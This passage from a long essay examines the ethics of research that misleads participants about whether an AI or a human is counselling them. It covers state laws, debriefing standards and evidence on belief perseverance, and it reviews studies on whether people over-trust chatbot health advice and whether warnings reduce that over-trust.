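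Most counselling chatbots are not on the Annex III list, so these two articles won't apply to a typical observed session. A chatbot that diagnoses or treats an illness may count as a medical device, in which case its developers also have to follow the EU's rules on clinical investigations.

### US state laws

Commercial chatbots that pose as therapists are easy to find. For Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), testers talked to five of the most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on the platform Character.AI. Several states have passed laws aimed at such products, and by January 2026 at least five were in force:

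| State | What the law covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Mental health chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is AI before use, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks |
| Nevada | AI offered as mental health care | Do not claim that the AI can provide professional mental health care |
| Illinois | Therapy services offered to the public | A licensed professional must provide therapy; AI may not conduct it |
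| New York | AI companions | Tell users they are not talking to a human at the start and at least every three hours |
| California | Companion chatbots | Disclose the AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human |

Legislators wrote these laws for products, and it is often unclear whether they cover research prototypes. California's law concerns chatbots that can sustain a relationship over many conversations, which a one-hour session with a new chatbot may not involve. Illinois restricts services offered "to the public", so a closed study with a few recruited participants may fall outside its law. But research is not among the Illinois law's listed exceptions, which are religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials.

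An ethics board's power to waive parts of the Common Rule doesn't extend to state law. A team recruiting online should find out where its participants live and check the current law in each of those states before telling anyone that an AI counsellor is human. These laws still leave much to ethics boards. The Illinois exception for peer support, for example, might well have covered Koko.

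## How much can debriefing repair?

Debriefing covers what researchers tell and offer participants after a session. Roseanna Sommers and Franklin Miller (2013), whom Um quotes, give it four purposes in studies that use deception: to remove false beliefs, to relieve distress, to justify the deception to the people it misled, and to let them withdraw their data. A debriefing can achieve one of these and fail at another. For example, a participant may understand that an AI wrote her counsellor's replies and still feel humiliated, or she may feel fine but still believe something false that the AI told her about her medicine.

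### What the APA requires

Standard 8.07(c) of the APA's ethics code requires researchers to explain a deception by the end of data collection, and preferably as soon as each participant finishes. If a study recruits for six months and an earlier explanation isn't feasible, its first participant could stay misled for most of that time. The APA's draft revision changes the deadline to "immediately after data collection", but still doesn't specify whether that means one person's data or everyone's.

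Standard 8.08 applies whether or not a study used deception. Psychologists must promptly offer participants information about the research and take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know about. If they become aware that the research has harmed a participant, they must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm. Miketta and Friese (2024), in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, point out that "become aware" could mean waiting for complaints or checking on participants. Counselling researchers should check, because a participant who is embarrassed about confiding in a machine is unlikely to complain to the researchers who deceived her.

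### False beliefs that survive correction

In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them false scores, and then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance. People given high scores still rated their ability at the task higher than people given low scores rated theirs. Participants had probably found their own explanations for the scores before the debriefing. Someone who explained a high score by remembering a time they comforted a depressed friend can still treat that memory as evidence of insight after learning that the score was false.

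In a second experiment, the researchers added a "process debriefing", which explained how a belief can outlast the evidence for it. This removed most of the participants' false beliefs about themselves. Miketta and Friese describe a "revised outcome debriefing" that Cathy McFarland and colleagues developed later. Participants learned that their scores were false and that the test itself was invalid, which worked better than correcting the scores alone.

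A counselling chatbot can create similar beliefs by accident. Suppose it tells a participant that she pushes people away because she fears rejection, and she spends half an hour recalling break-ups that fit. Learning afterwards that an AI wrote the remark doesn't remove those memories. The researcher should also explain that the chatbot had no valid way to assess her personality, but shouldn't tell her the remark was wrong, because the researcher doesn't know whether it was.

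Careful debriefing can correct even very personal false beliefs. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) report on 123 adults whom researchers had misled with an invented story about getting lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. The story included details from a relative, usually the participant's mother. By the end of two video interviews, 17 participants said they remembered the event and another 64 believed it had happened.

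The interviewer then asked each participant to guess which of four childhood events was false, revealed the answer, and explained who had invented the story and why. Interviewers spoke slowly and taught participants how memory can mislead. Immediately afterwards, only eight people still believed the story, though 13 reported a memory of it. Three days later, six of the 101 people who answered a survey reported a memory of it. Only two of those six also believed the event was real, and they may have got lost on some other occasion.

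Brief written debriefings seem less reliable. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with harmless content. Among people who read a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. The 5.9-point improvement could easily have been due to chance. Standard debriefings worked better for harmless myths, such as toilets flushing in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

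The researchers then tried giving a detailed correction as soon as participants had answered the main questions, and requiring them to click a button affirming that they had seen false information. Some of the 4,772 people in two experiments got this version, which improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale. The standard version had no discernible effect. But the text beside the button also stated the correct answer, so some participants may have repeated it without believing it. Clayton and colleagues call for research on whether the change is sincere and lasts.

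*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) provides better evidence of lasting correction. The researchers followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs had declined, and small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) proposes supplementing a correction by teaching people about belief perseverance bias and giving them arguments for the opposite view.

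For AI health advice, this evidence favours specific corrections over general warnings. Telling a participant that the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes gives her no particular reason to doubt the claim she remembers. If the chatbot said her antidepressant was making her tired, the researcher should tell her that the chatbot couldn't determine this, that tiredness has many other causes, and that her doctor can check for them.

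### Distress after the truth

Correcting a belief doesn't necessarily improve how someone feels. Miketta and Friese tested this with Cyberball, a four-minute computer game in which participants think they are throwing a virtual ball with two other people, but a program controls both of the other players. In one version, these players include the participant throughout, and in the other they stop throwing her the ball after she has caught it twice.

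The researchers ran two studies with 177 university students in total. Half of the students rated their mood before reading a revised outcome debriefing, and the other half rated it afterwards. The debriefing explained that the other players and their universities didn't exist, and that the computer had followed a script. All the students had to confirm that they understood this.

| Average mood (1–5) | Excluded, not yet debriefed | Included, not yet debriefed | Excluded, debriefed | Included, debriefed |
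|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, study 1 | 1.91 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 2.46 |
| Negative, study 1 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| Positive, study 2 | 2.67 | 3.17 | 2.83 | 3.26 |
| Negative, study 2 | 1.77 | 1.34 | 1.66 | 1.27 |

Even after the debriefing, excluded students felt worse than included ones by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The debriefing may have helped a little, since every gap in the table is slightly smaller in the debriefed groups, but the studies were too small to show this reliably. The distress was also mild, with excluded students' negative mood averaging less than 2 on a scale that starts at 1.

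In the second study, 52 of the 92 students answered a follow-up survey online. Students excluded during the game reported more unpleasant thoughts and feelings about it than those included (2.03 against 1.61 out of 5). Miketta and Friese write that these effects lasted more than a day, because students replied after 42 hours on average. But half replied within about 11 hours, so the evidence is stronger for the same evening than for the next day.

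Miketta and Friese also cite an earlier finding that exclusion can hurt people even when they know from the start that a computer controls the other players. Similarly, if a participant in a counselling study discloses abuse and gets a breathing exercise in reply, learning that software wrote the reply may not make it hurt less. She may need someone to respond properly to her disclosure.

Miketta and Friese suggest treating a debriefing as a second intervention that has to be at least as strong as the first. After Cyberball, for example, participants could write about times when other people had liked and included them. The researchers didn't test this. They also recommend measuring well-being after the debriefing, which few researchers seem to do. None of the 39 Cyberball papers they reviewed from 2021 reported whether the debriefing had worked.

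Studies that ask people how they feel about being deceived are more reassuring. In *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* (2025), which tested how bystanders respond to signs of a coming sexual assault, participants learned the true aim in an interview. None reported distress, and one called the experience "fun". In *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* (2026), 38 people learned that a stranger whose money they had gambled with didn't exist. The researchers noticed no distress.

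These answers probably make participants look more content than they were, because telling an interviewer "I am fine" is easier than accusing her of lying. Greene and colleagues reduced this pressure by having someone other than the interviewer send the follow-up survey. The deceptions were also less personal than a false counsellor would be, since losing a stranger one has never spoken to is different from losing someone who spent 50 minutes listening to one's problems.

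### What happened after the reveal in Hong Kong

In Keung and So's label experiment, 55 people learned that their supposedly human counsellor was an AI. Their average stress rating was 5.75 out of 10 after the chat and 5.64 after the reveal. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.49), and the confidence interval rules out an average increase of more than about 0.16 points. This is good evidence that the reveal did not make the group as a whole much more stressed about their problems.

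But the question covered only the problem each person had brought to the session. A participant who was worried about an exam could be furious with the researchers without being any more worried about the exam. She might also be less willing to try online counselling again, or embarrassed about what she had typed. The rating wouldn't measure any of these effects, or whether the researchers had wronged her.

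The average could also hide a few people who reacted badly. If stress rose by three points for five participants and fell by about 0.4 points for each of the other 50, the average would still fall by 0.11. This pattern is compatible with the spread of changes that Keung and So report. The average would also leave out anyone who was too upset to complete the last questionnaire. A better survey would also ask how people felt about having been misled, whether they regretted anything they had disclosed, and whether they wanted to talk to someone. The researchers should then read each person's answers, because anyone who is very distressed needs help even if the average improves.

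The timing left participants misled for longer than necessary. The researchers revealed the deception only after the first survey, which participants could put off for up to 12 hours, and explained the study's real aims only after the second, which could take another 12. A participant could therefore spend half a day believing that a person had considered her situation. She might follow the advice for that reason, or tell her husband about the kind counsellor she had found.

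Keung and So gave participants 12 hours to respond because many people in Hong Kong work long days, and a short deadline could have made more of them drop out. They acknowledge that the delay may have made the ratings less accurate. Participants could instead have set aside ten more minutes for the session, answered the five questions about the counsellor straight after the chat, and then learned the truth. This would have shortened both the delay before the ratings and the deception.

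Keung and So don't report when the 20 dropouts left or which group they were in. Assignment was random, so perhaps ten were expecting a human or thought they had talked to one. Anyone who left before completing the first survey would have missed the reveal unless the researchers contacted them separately. Keung and So don't mention doing so, or say whether all 27 people excluded for short chats learned the truth.

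The researchers could probably have reached these people, since they had sent participants reminders and contacted each one individually to assign groups. Only those who completed everything received the HK$50 shopping voucher, so someone who left early may not have been paid or told the truth.

*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* explains that people can leave an online study by closing the browser window, and then they miss both the debriefing and the chance to withdraw their data. Researchers can prevent this by collecting a contact address at the start and promising to send everyone a full explanation, including people who leave early. The message needs a neutral subject line, because one like "The truth about your counsellor" could reveal the session to anyone who shares the participant's phone. If a team can't contact people who leave, it shouldn't deceive participants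 about who is counselling them.

### A model debriefing script

This script is for a hypothetical label experiment on a live video call. The participant agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead her about who was replying. She has just rated the session, and the researcher has asked who she thought was writing.

> Thank you for taking part. We told you that a counsellor called Grace was replying to you, but Grace doesn't exist and an AI wrote every reply. We added the pauses to make it seem as if someone was typing. As the consent form explained, I read your messages as you sent them, and Northgate, the company that runs the AI, received them too. We wanted to find out whether people rate the same replies differently when they think a human wrote them, and we didn't think we could measure that properly if you knew the truth while you were chatting. It was our decision to mislead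 you, and it's fine to be annoyed about it. The AI also told you that you could halve your sleeping tablets once you felt calmer. Please don't change the dose without asking your doctor or pharmacist, because cutting down too quickly can be dangerous. Did it suggest anything else that you were thinking of doing? How do you feel about what I've just told you, and about the problem you discussed? Our psychologist, Dr Rao, can join this call now if you'd like to talk to her. I'm also sending you her number, the number of a crisis line that is open all night, and a link where you can choose whether we keep your ratings, your conversation, both or neither. You'll get the full payment whatever you choose, and you don't have to decide in front of me. The link works until the end of next month, and if we don't hear from you by then, we'll delete the conversation. We can't promise when Northgate will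 delete its copy, but its normal limit is 30 days. May a colleague contact you in three days to ask how you are? You can say no. We can also send you the results when the study is finished. Before we stop, could you tell me in your own words who was replying to you?

Before revealing anything, the researcher asks the participant what she believed, because the explanation would influence her answer. The researcher then explains the invented name and the pauses as well as the label, following the logic of the revised outcome debriefing. If the researcher explained only the label, the participant might conclude that a real Grace had used AI to draft her replies.

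Northern Illinois University's *research deception guidelines* also require researchers to explain how reality differed from what participants were led to believe, and why they were deceived. Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* adds that participants should be able to ask questions and be offered the results. The script gives the reason second because participants who hear a long justification first may spend it wondering what the researchers have done.

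The researcher can correct the advice about sleeping tablets only if somebody competent has followed the chat. AMIE's supervising physicians could correct such advice on the same call because they had watched every exchange. If the observer has no clinical training, a clinician should read the transcript the same day and phone the participant about any dangerous advice. A researcher who spots nothing wrong shouldn't tell the participant that all the advice was sound.

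The question about her feelings comes before the offer of help, so she can say she is upset without having to ask for a psychologist. The colleague's call three days later gives her another chance to say so, because some people become angry only after they have had time to think. People who were truthfully told they were chatting with an AI also need a debriefing, though a shorter one. They should learn that the researchers misled other participants, and get the same corrections to any bad advice.

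### Consent after the fact

Northern Illinois University describes the right to withdraw data as compensation for the missing consent, because it lets participants control whether the study includes their data. Um argues that this can't restore the choice they lost. After a debriefing, a participant can understand, forgive or tolerate what happened, but she can no longer decline to take part. Um compares this to taking someone's money without permission, which is stealing rather than borrowing even if the owner later forgives the thief.

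Um is right that withdrawal isn't retrospective consent. In a counselling study, the participant has already spent the hour and disclosed her problem, and the researcher can't forget what he has read. But by withdrawing, she can still stop other researchers from reading the conversation and keep her words out of the published paper. An ethics board should therefore require researchers to offer withdrawal, but shouldn't treat the offer as a reason to approve a deception it would otherwise reject.

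Under the APA's exception for studies that involve deception, psychologists may wait until the debriefing to get consent to use a recording, and they can't use it if the participant doesn't agree. A counselling team should still ask before recording, since it can do so without revealing who is replying, and ask again once the participant knows who was replying.

The offer to remove data has practical limits too. If the team separates conversations from names after a month, it may be unable to find a conversation that a participant later wants removed, so participants need to know the deadline. Withdrawals can also bias the results, because the people most upset by the deception may be the most likely to remove their data. Researchers should publish the number of withdrawals, and may keep that count even when they delete everything else.

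None of Greene and colleagues' 123 participants withdrew their data, although the team offered them the chance on the call and again in the follow-up survey. This suggests that most people don't object strongly after a careful explanation. But the student researchers had recruited mainly through their personal networks, and it is awkward to ask a friend's classmate to discard data she has collected. The participants also hadn't been discussing current personal problems with someone they took for a counsellor. Letting participants withdraw through a private link is fairer than asking them on the call.

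### When researchers might not debrief

The APA's code lets psychologists delay or withhold information if scientific or humane values justify it, as long as they take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. The usual scientific reason is that participants may talk to future participants. If one student tells her classmates that the counsellor is an AI, the experiment won't work on them. But researchers can ask participants to keep the secret until a set date. They could also hold back the detailed hypothesis for a few weeks, if they immediately reveal who was replying and correct any bad advice.

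Researchers should tell participants the truth even when it may hurt. Suppose a lonely man says that Grace was the first person who had ever understood him. Letting him keep believing it would be kinder that evening, but he may ask to speak to her again, judge his next counsellor against her, or read about the study in a newspaper. The researchers would then have to keep lying or let him find out alone. They should tell him while a psychologist is available, and call him the next day.

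Researchers have a better case for withholding painful information that isn't needed to correct a deception. If they recruited someone because she scored highly on a loneliness questionnaire, they can tell her how they chose participants and give her the score only if she asks. The same approach would suit psychological profiles like those in the study of the chatbot Day. Researchers should tell participants that a profile exists and let them decide whether to read it.

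Sommers and Miller would allow researchers to omit debriefing only if it is impracticable, the deception is innocuous, and no reasonable person would object to having been involved. A study that secretly counted how many people clicked a blue button rather than a green one might meet all three conditions. A study with a false counsellor fails at least the last two, so if participants would be hard to reach afterwards, that is a reason to change the study before it starts.

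## Do studies leave participants trusting AI health advice too much?

If a session goes well, a participant may leave with too favourable an impression of how reliable chatbots are. Debriefing can correct what the chatbot told her during the session, but no researcher will be there to correct the answer the next time she asks a chatbot about a medicine.

### Measuring over-trust

Over-trust means relying on advice more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 pieces of health advice, and 80 are right. If she follows 95, her reliance exceeds the chatbot's accuracy by 15 percentage points, and at least 15 of the pieces she follows are wrong.

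A gap of zero can also hide a problem. If 80 of 100 pieces of advice are right, someone who follows 80 but can't tell good advice from bad will accept about 64 right pieces and 16 wrong ones, and reject 16 right ones. Researchers therefore need to count both the wrong advice people accept and the right advice they reject. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's warmth affects reliance, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI output, which doesn't cover rejecting correct advice.

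*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted the AI's right answer 64.3% of the time, and physicians whose own answer was right resisted the AI's wrong answer 64.6% of the time. When the AI's answer came with a source that the physician thought supported it, adoption of right answers rose from 34% to 77%, but resistance to wrong ones fell from 92% to 35%. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think its source supported it, so the sources may not have caused the whole change. Still, research teams shouldn't assume that citing sources protects participants from a chatbot's mistakes.

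Studies with the public usually measure stated trust (how reliable people say the advice is) or intention (what they say they would do with it). Both are easier to measure than action, which is what people actually do, such as halving a dose, cancelling an appointment or looking the claim up first. People can trust a chatbot in general without being ready to act on what it tells them. In an experiment reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI higher on qualities such as competence and honesty than on anything that involved following its advice or giving it personal information.

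### Can people recognise bad medical advice?

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) used 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health platform. The researchers had GPT-3 answer them, asked four physicians to judge its answers, and classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant saw ten questions with answers, drawn at random from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

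In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did about as well as chance, correctly identifying the source of 50% of doctors' answers, 53% of high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of low-accuracy AI answers. Their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In another, participants rated the answers without knowing the source:

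| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would then seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. No difference in the last two rows was statistically significant.

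The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because other physicians who didn't know who had written the answers found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI's as a whole. The doctors also wrote some of their answers hastily, and one about taping fingers is full of typing errors. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand and may have rated them lower because of the writing.

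It is more worrying that participants hardly noticed the difference in accuracy that physicians saw between the two kinds of AI answer. But the "low-accuracy" group also included answers that no physician had called wrong, such as those that one physician thought accurate and the other three rated "maybe". A layperson who trusts an answer like that isn't making much of a mistake.

Participants were also imagining themselves as the patient. The experiments measured their stated trust and intentions but gave them no chance to act. Saying you would follow advice about somebody else's cough carries no risk, and a worried parent might phone a doctor whatever the chatbot had written.

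### When good advice doesn't get through

People can make bad decisions after using a chatbot for reasons other than trusting it too much, such as leaving out a symptom or overlooking the right suggestion among several wrong ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues collected enough detail to tell some of these problems apart.

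The study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten fictional scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

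The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
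| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so at most about 48% of its members named one. It did about as well as the other groups at choosing the level of care. People with a chatbot therefore did no better than people without one, although the models could give most of the right answers.

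The top half of the table shows that models named a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario. This was partly because participants didn't tell them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the participant never added more. Trusting the chatbot less wouldn't have fixed this failure of communication.

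Participants then left out the relevant condition in roughly half or more of the conversations in which the model had named one. They also accepted irrelevant suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in the end, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

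Some participants probably trusted the models too much. One explained a decision by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". But another held back information to test the model's suggestions. The published figures don't show how many of the wrong answers came from the models and how many came from the participants, so the study doesn't establish how often participants trusted the models too much.

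Anyone running an observed session should check what the participant understood as well as what the chatbot wrote. A clinician could find the correct advice in a transcript and not realise that the participant went home believing something else.

### Tests of newer models

Both studies used models that companies have since replaced. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Newer models answer medical questions more accurately and may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms, but people's ability to judge an answer won't have improved as quickly.

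There is still little evidence on how ordinary people use the newer models. Zhou and colleagues showed 500 US adults conversations written by GPT-5.2, but they measured trust and didn't test whether anyone could spot an error. In a larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people assessed fictional cases, some with an AI model and some with a search engine. According to another record of the trial, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, the model was DeepSeek, and participants first guessed without any help. This would let the researchers see whether the AI led anyone to abandon a right answer. The trial finished in July 2025, but the team doesn't appear to have published its results.

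*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied the details to get 960 responses. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. So a newer product could still make dangerous mistakes, at least with written cases. A real person might describe the same emergency differently and get a better or worse answer.

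The researchers also refer to evidence that patients act on AI advice whatever its quality. Shekar and colleagues' experiments don't show this, since their participants weren't patients and didn't act on the advice. If 52% of emergencies get the wrong advice, it matters a great deal how many people would follow it, which a test without users can't measure.

### What a session may teach

The closest evidence on how taking part affects people comes from the AMIE study of Google's medical chatbot. Patients completed a questionnaire about their general attitudes to AI before the chat, after it and after their clinic appointment. Brodeur and colleagues found that attitudes improved after the chat (*p* < 0.001), with patients seeing AI as more useful and having fewer concerns about it. Attitudes were about the same after the appointment (*p* = 0.86), so the improvement lasted at least that long.

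Patients' attitudes to AI can improve without their trusting it too much. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Some of the improvement may also have been justified, because AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. However, its top suggestion was right in only 56% of cases, so a patient who remembers only that suggestion should trust it much less.

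Patients risk carrying their good opinion of AMIE over to chatbots that nobody is supervising. They received their invitations through their own clinic's online portal, and the hospital's name may have worked as an endorsement. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certification made people trust an AI system more before they used it and made them less vigilant. In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy when they were labelled as written by a doctor. A patient might conclude that her hospital approves of medical chatbots, when it has approved only an experiment with one. Patients who mistake the session for treatment, known as a therapeutic misconception, may be especially likely to think so.

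When a physician monitors a study session, patients have good reason to be less wary of the AI's advice, because the physician will catch a dangerous answer. It would be a mistake for them to be as trusting at home, where no physician is checking. The physician's corrections may even add to this misplaced trust, if patients remember that the errors were corrected but forget that the physician corrected them.

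One good session is also little evidence that a chatbot is safe. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 50. After a single session, 98% of participants will have received no dangerous advice. If they then have ten more conversations at home, about 18% of them will receive it at least once. The AMIE study's exclusions also meant that participants used the chatbot only for problems it was more likely to handle well.

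The AMIE study can't show that any of this happened, though all of it is plausible. The study had a single arm, in which every patient used the same chatbot at the same hospital while a physician watched, so there was no comparison group. Patients completed the second questionnaire after the physician's debriefing, so their answers may reflect a pleasant talk with a doctor. Brodeur and colleagues also acknowledge that patients may have given higher ratings because they knew they were being observed. The supervising physicians warned that patients and clinicians might come to rely on AMIE too much in future, but they had not measured this.

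A randomised study could test the idea. Researchers could give volunteers the same fictional complaint and the same chatbot. Half would see a hospital's name on the screen, and a physician would watch half of the volunteers in each group. Another group would have no chat. Three weeks later, everyone would judge a set of chatbot answers, some of them wrong, and report how often they had asked a chatbot about their health since the session. If the people who had seen the hospital's name accepted more wrong answers than those who had chatted without it, the name would be the cause. Fictional complaints are essential because removing the physician from real patients would be hard to justify.

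### Fictional cases, corrections and follow-up

The simplest way to protect participants is to use fictional scenarios. Bean and colleagues did this to limit risk, since bad advice about a headache participants don't have can't harm them. But fictional scenarios are less realistic, because a person who is frightened and in pain from a real headache may trust a reassuring answer that a calm volunteer would question.

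Fictional scenarios can also match participants' real health problems. Zhou and colleagues based theirs on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and many of their 500 participants must have had at least one of these problems. At the end, the researchers warned everyone not to rely on the example answers, which no professional had checked. They also gave everyone the full information about AI's risks, including people who had seen only a generic disclaimer, and told them where to find reliable help. This is a good model for other studies, although its effect is unknown because the researchers had already taken their measurements.

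Correcting a chatbot's error, as in the debriefing script, deals with one false belief. The researcher should also guard against over-trust by telling the participant that nobody will be checking the answers at home. If the chatbot made no errors, the participant has seen only good answers, and the researcher needs to do more, such as describing a real failure. Bean and colleagues found two people who described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. That example takes a minute to explain and is easier to remember than a statement that AI can be wrong, though nobody seems to have tested whether it would make participants more careful.

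In a follow-up call like the one that script offers, the researcher can also ask whether the participant has acted on anything the chatbot suggested, while there may still be time to correct a mistake. In a second call a month or two later, the researcher can ask whether she uses chatbots for health advice more than before, and whether she checks what they tell her. Brodeur and colleagues looked at patients' records eight weeks after their appointments to confirm the diagnoses. Asking patients about their chatbot use at the same point would have taken little extra work, and would have come closer to measuring what they do than another attitude scale.

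### Do warnings work?

*Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* reports a randomised experiment from March and April 2026 with 768 college students, who imagined that their university had introduced a chatbot to answer questions about stress, sleep and finding help. A quarter of them read only this description. Another quarter also read a privacy assurance that the chatbot would collect little personal information and protect it. A third group, also a quarter, read the description and a professional-boundary warning that the chatbot couldn't replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care and that users should contact professionals if their distress was severe. The rest read the description and both messages.

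| Average rating (1–5) | Neither message | Privacy only | Warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of relying on it too much | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| Trust that recognises the chatbot's limits | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 |
| Willingness to use it for suitable problems | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |

The warning lowered the rated risk of overreliance by about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and raised the intention to seek professional help by a similar amount. With the warning, students were also slightly more willing to use the chatbot for suitable problems.

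But the study measured "risk" by asking students to predict how likely they were to follow advice without checking it or to put off getting help. Students who had just read that they should contact professionals may simply have been agreeing with the message. None of the students used a chatbot, and all of them studied in one country.

The privacy assurance raised students' sense of protection from 3.34 to 3.92, although there was no chatbot and no data to protect. People apparently believe such assurances when they read them, so researchers shouldn't promise privacy protections they can't provide.

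Zhou and colleagues tested longer warnings. A control group saw only the usual warning, "AI can make mistakes", under the example conversations. Four other groups first read a series of cards about AI's risks, each with an example of a bad answer. The cards were either general or specific to health, and came with or without an explanation of how language models produce such errors. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the control group and 2.73 among people who had seen cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining the causes had no clear additional effect (*p* = 0.071).

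The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence averaged 3.85 among those who had seen them and 3.97 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants did become more suspicious of AI. After seeing the cards, those who knew more about AI felt more confident and those who disliked analytical thinking felt less confident, but these results come from exploratory tests and need repeating.

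The evidence that warnings work is weaker for measures closer to behaviour. Warnings reliably change what people say about their trust, and in the student experiment they also changed intentions. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, where people discussed real conflicts with a flattering chatbot, explicit warnings didn't reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. An ethics board shouldn't accept a warning on the consent form as the only safeguard against over-trust.

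Research teams also cannot rely on the chatbot's answers to include a warning. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice from 27 models, found that the share of answers recommending a professional ranged from 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.7% for Grok 4.3. Statements that the AI was not a doctor have almost disappeared from some models, appearing in 19.3% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.4% from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of the audit's questions came from clinicians, who have little need for such warnings, but the differences between models are large enough that switching models mid-study could change how often participants see one. A fixed notice is more dependable. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), both the chat and the summary it produced carried a notice that no professional had reviewed the output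 and that patients should call emergency services in an emergency.

### When a warning does harm

Warnings can also put people off good advice. Suppose the chatbot is right 80 times out of 100, and people follow 90% of its advice without being able to tell good from bad. They follow 72 right pieces of advice and 18 wrong ones. If a strong warning cuts the share they follow to 60%, they follow 48 right pieces and 12 wrong ones, which is six fewer wrong pieces but also 24 fewer right ones.

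Whether that is a good trade depends on what the advice was and what people do instead. They lose little if they ask a pharmacist, but if they do nothing, and one of the 24 pieces of advice was to go to hospital with chest pain, the warning could lead to a death. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the cards shifted people's preference from AI towards web search for medical questions. That might be an improvement, but search in that study included Reddit and YouTube.

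Seeing a chatbot fail may have the same effect as a strong warning. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it had made better forecasts than a human. A researcher who shows participants the two haemorrhage answers should therefore explain that chatbots can miss an emergency, so reassurance from one isn't a reason to ignore a severe symptom.

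The most useful warning makes participants more wary of reassurance than of advice to get urgent help. A researcher could end a session by saying: "If a chatbot tells you to get urgent help, take it seriously. If it tells you not to worry and you are still worried, or it suggests changing a medicine, ask a doctor or pharmacist." Some people will go to hospital unnecessarily as a result, which wastes their time and the hospital's. But Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that chatbot users judged their cases more urgent than other participants did. Most participants in every group chose the wrong level of care, usually one that was not urgent enough.
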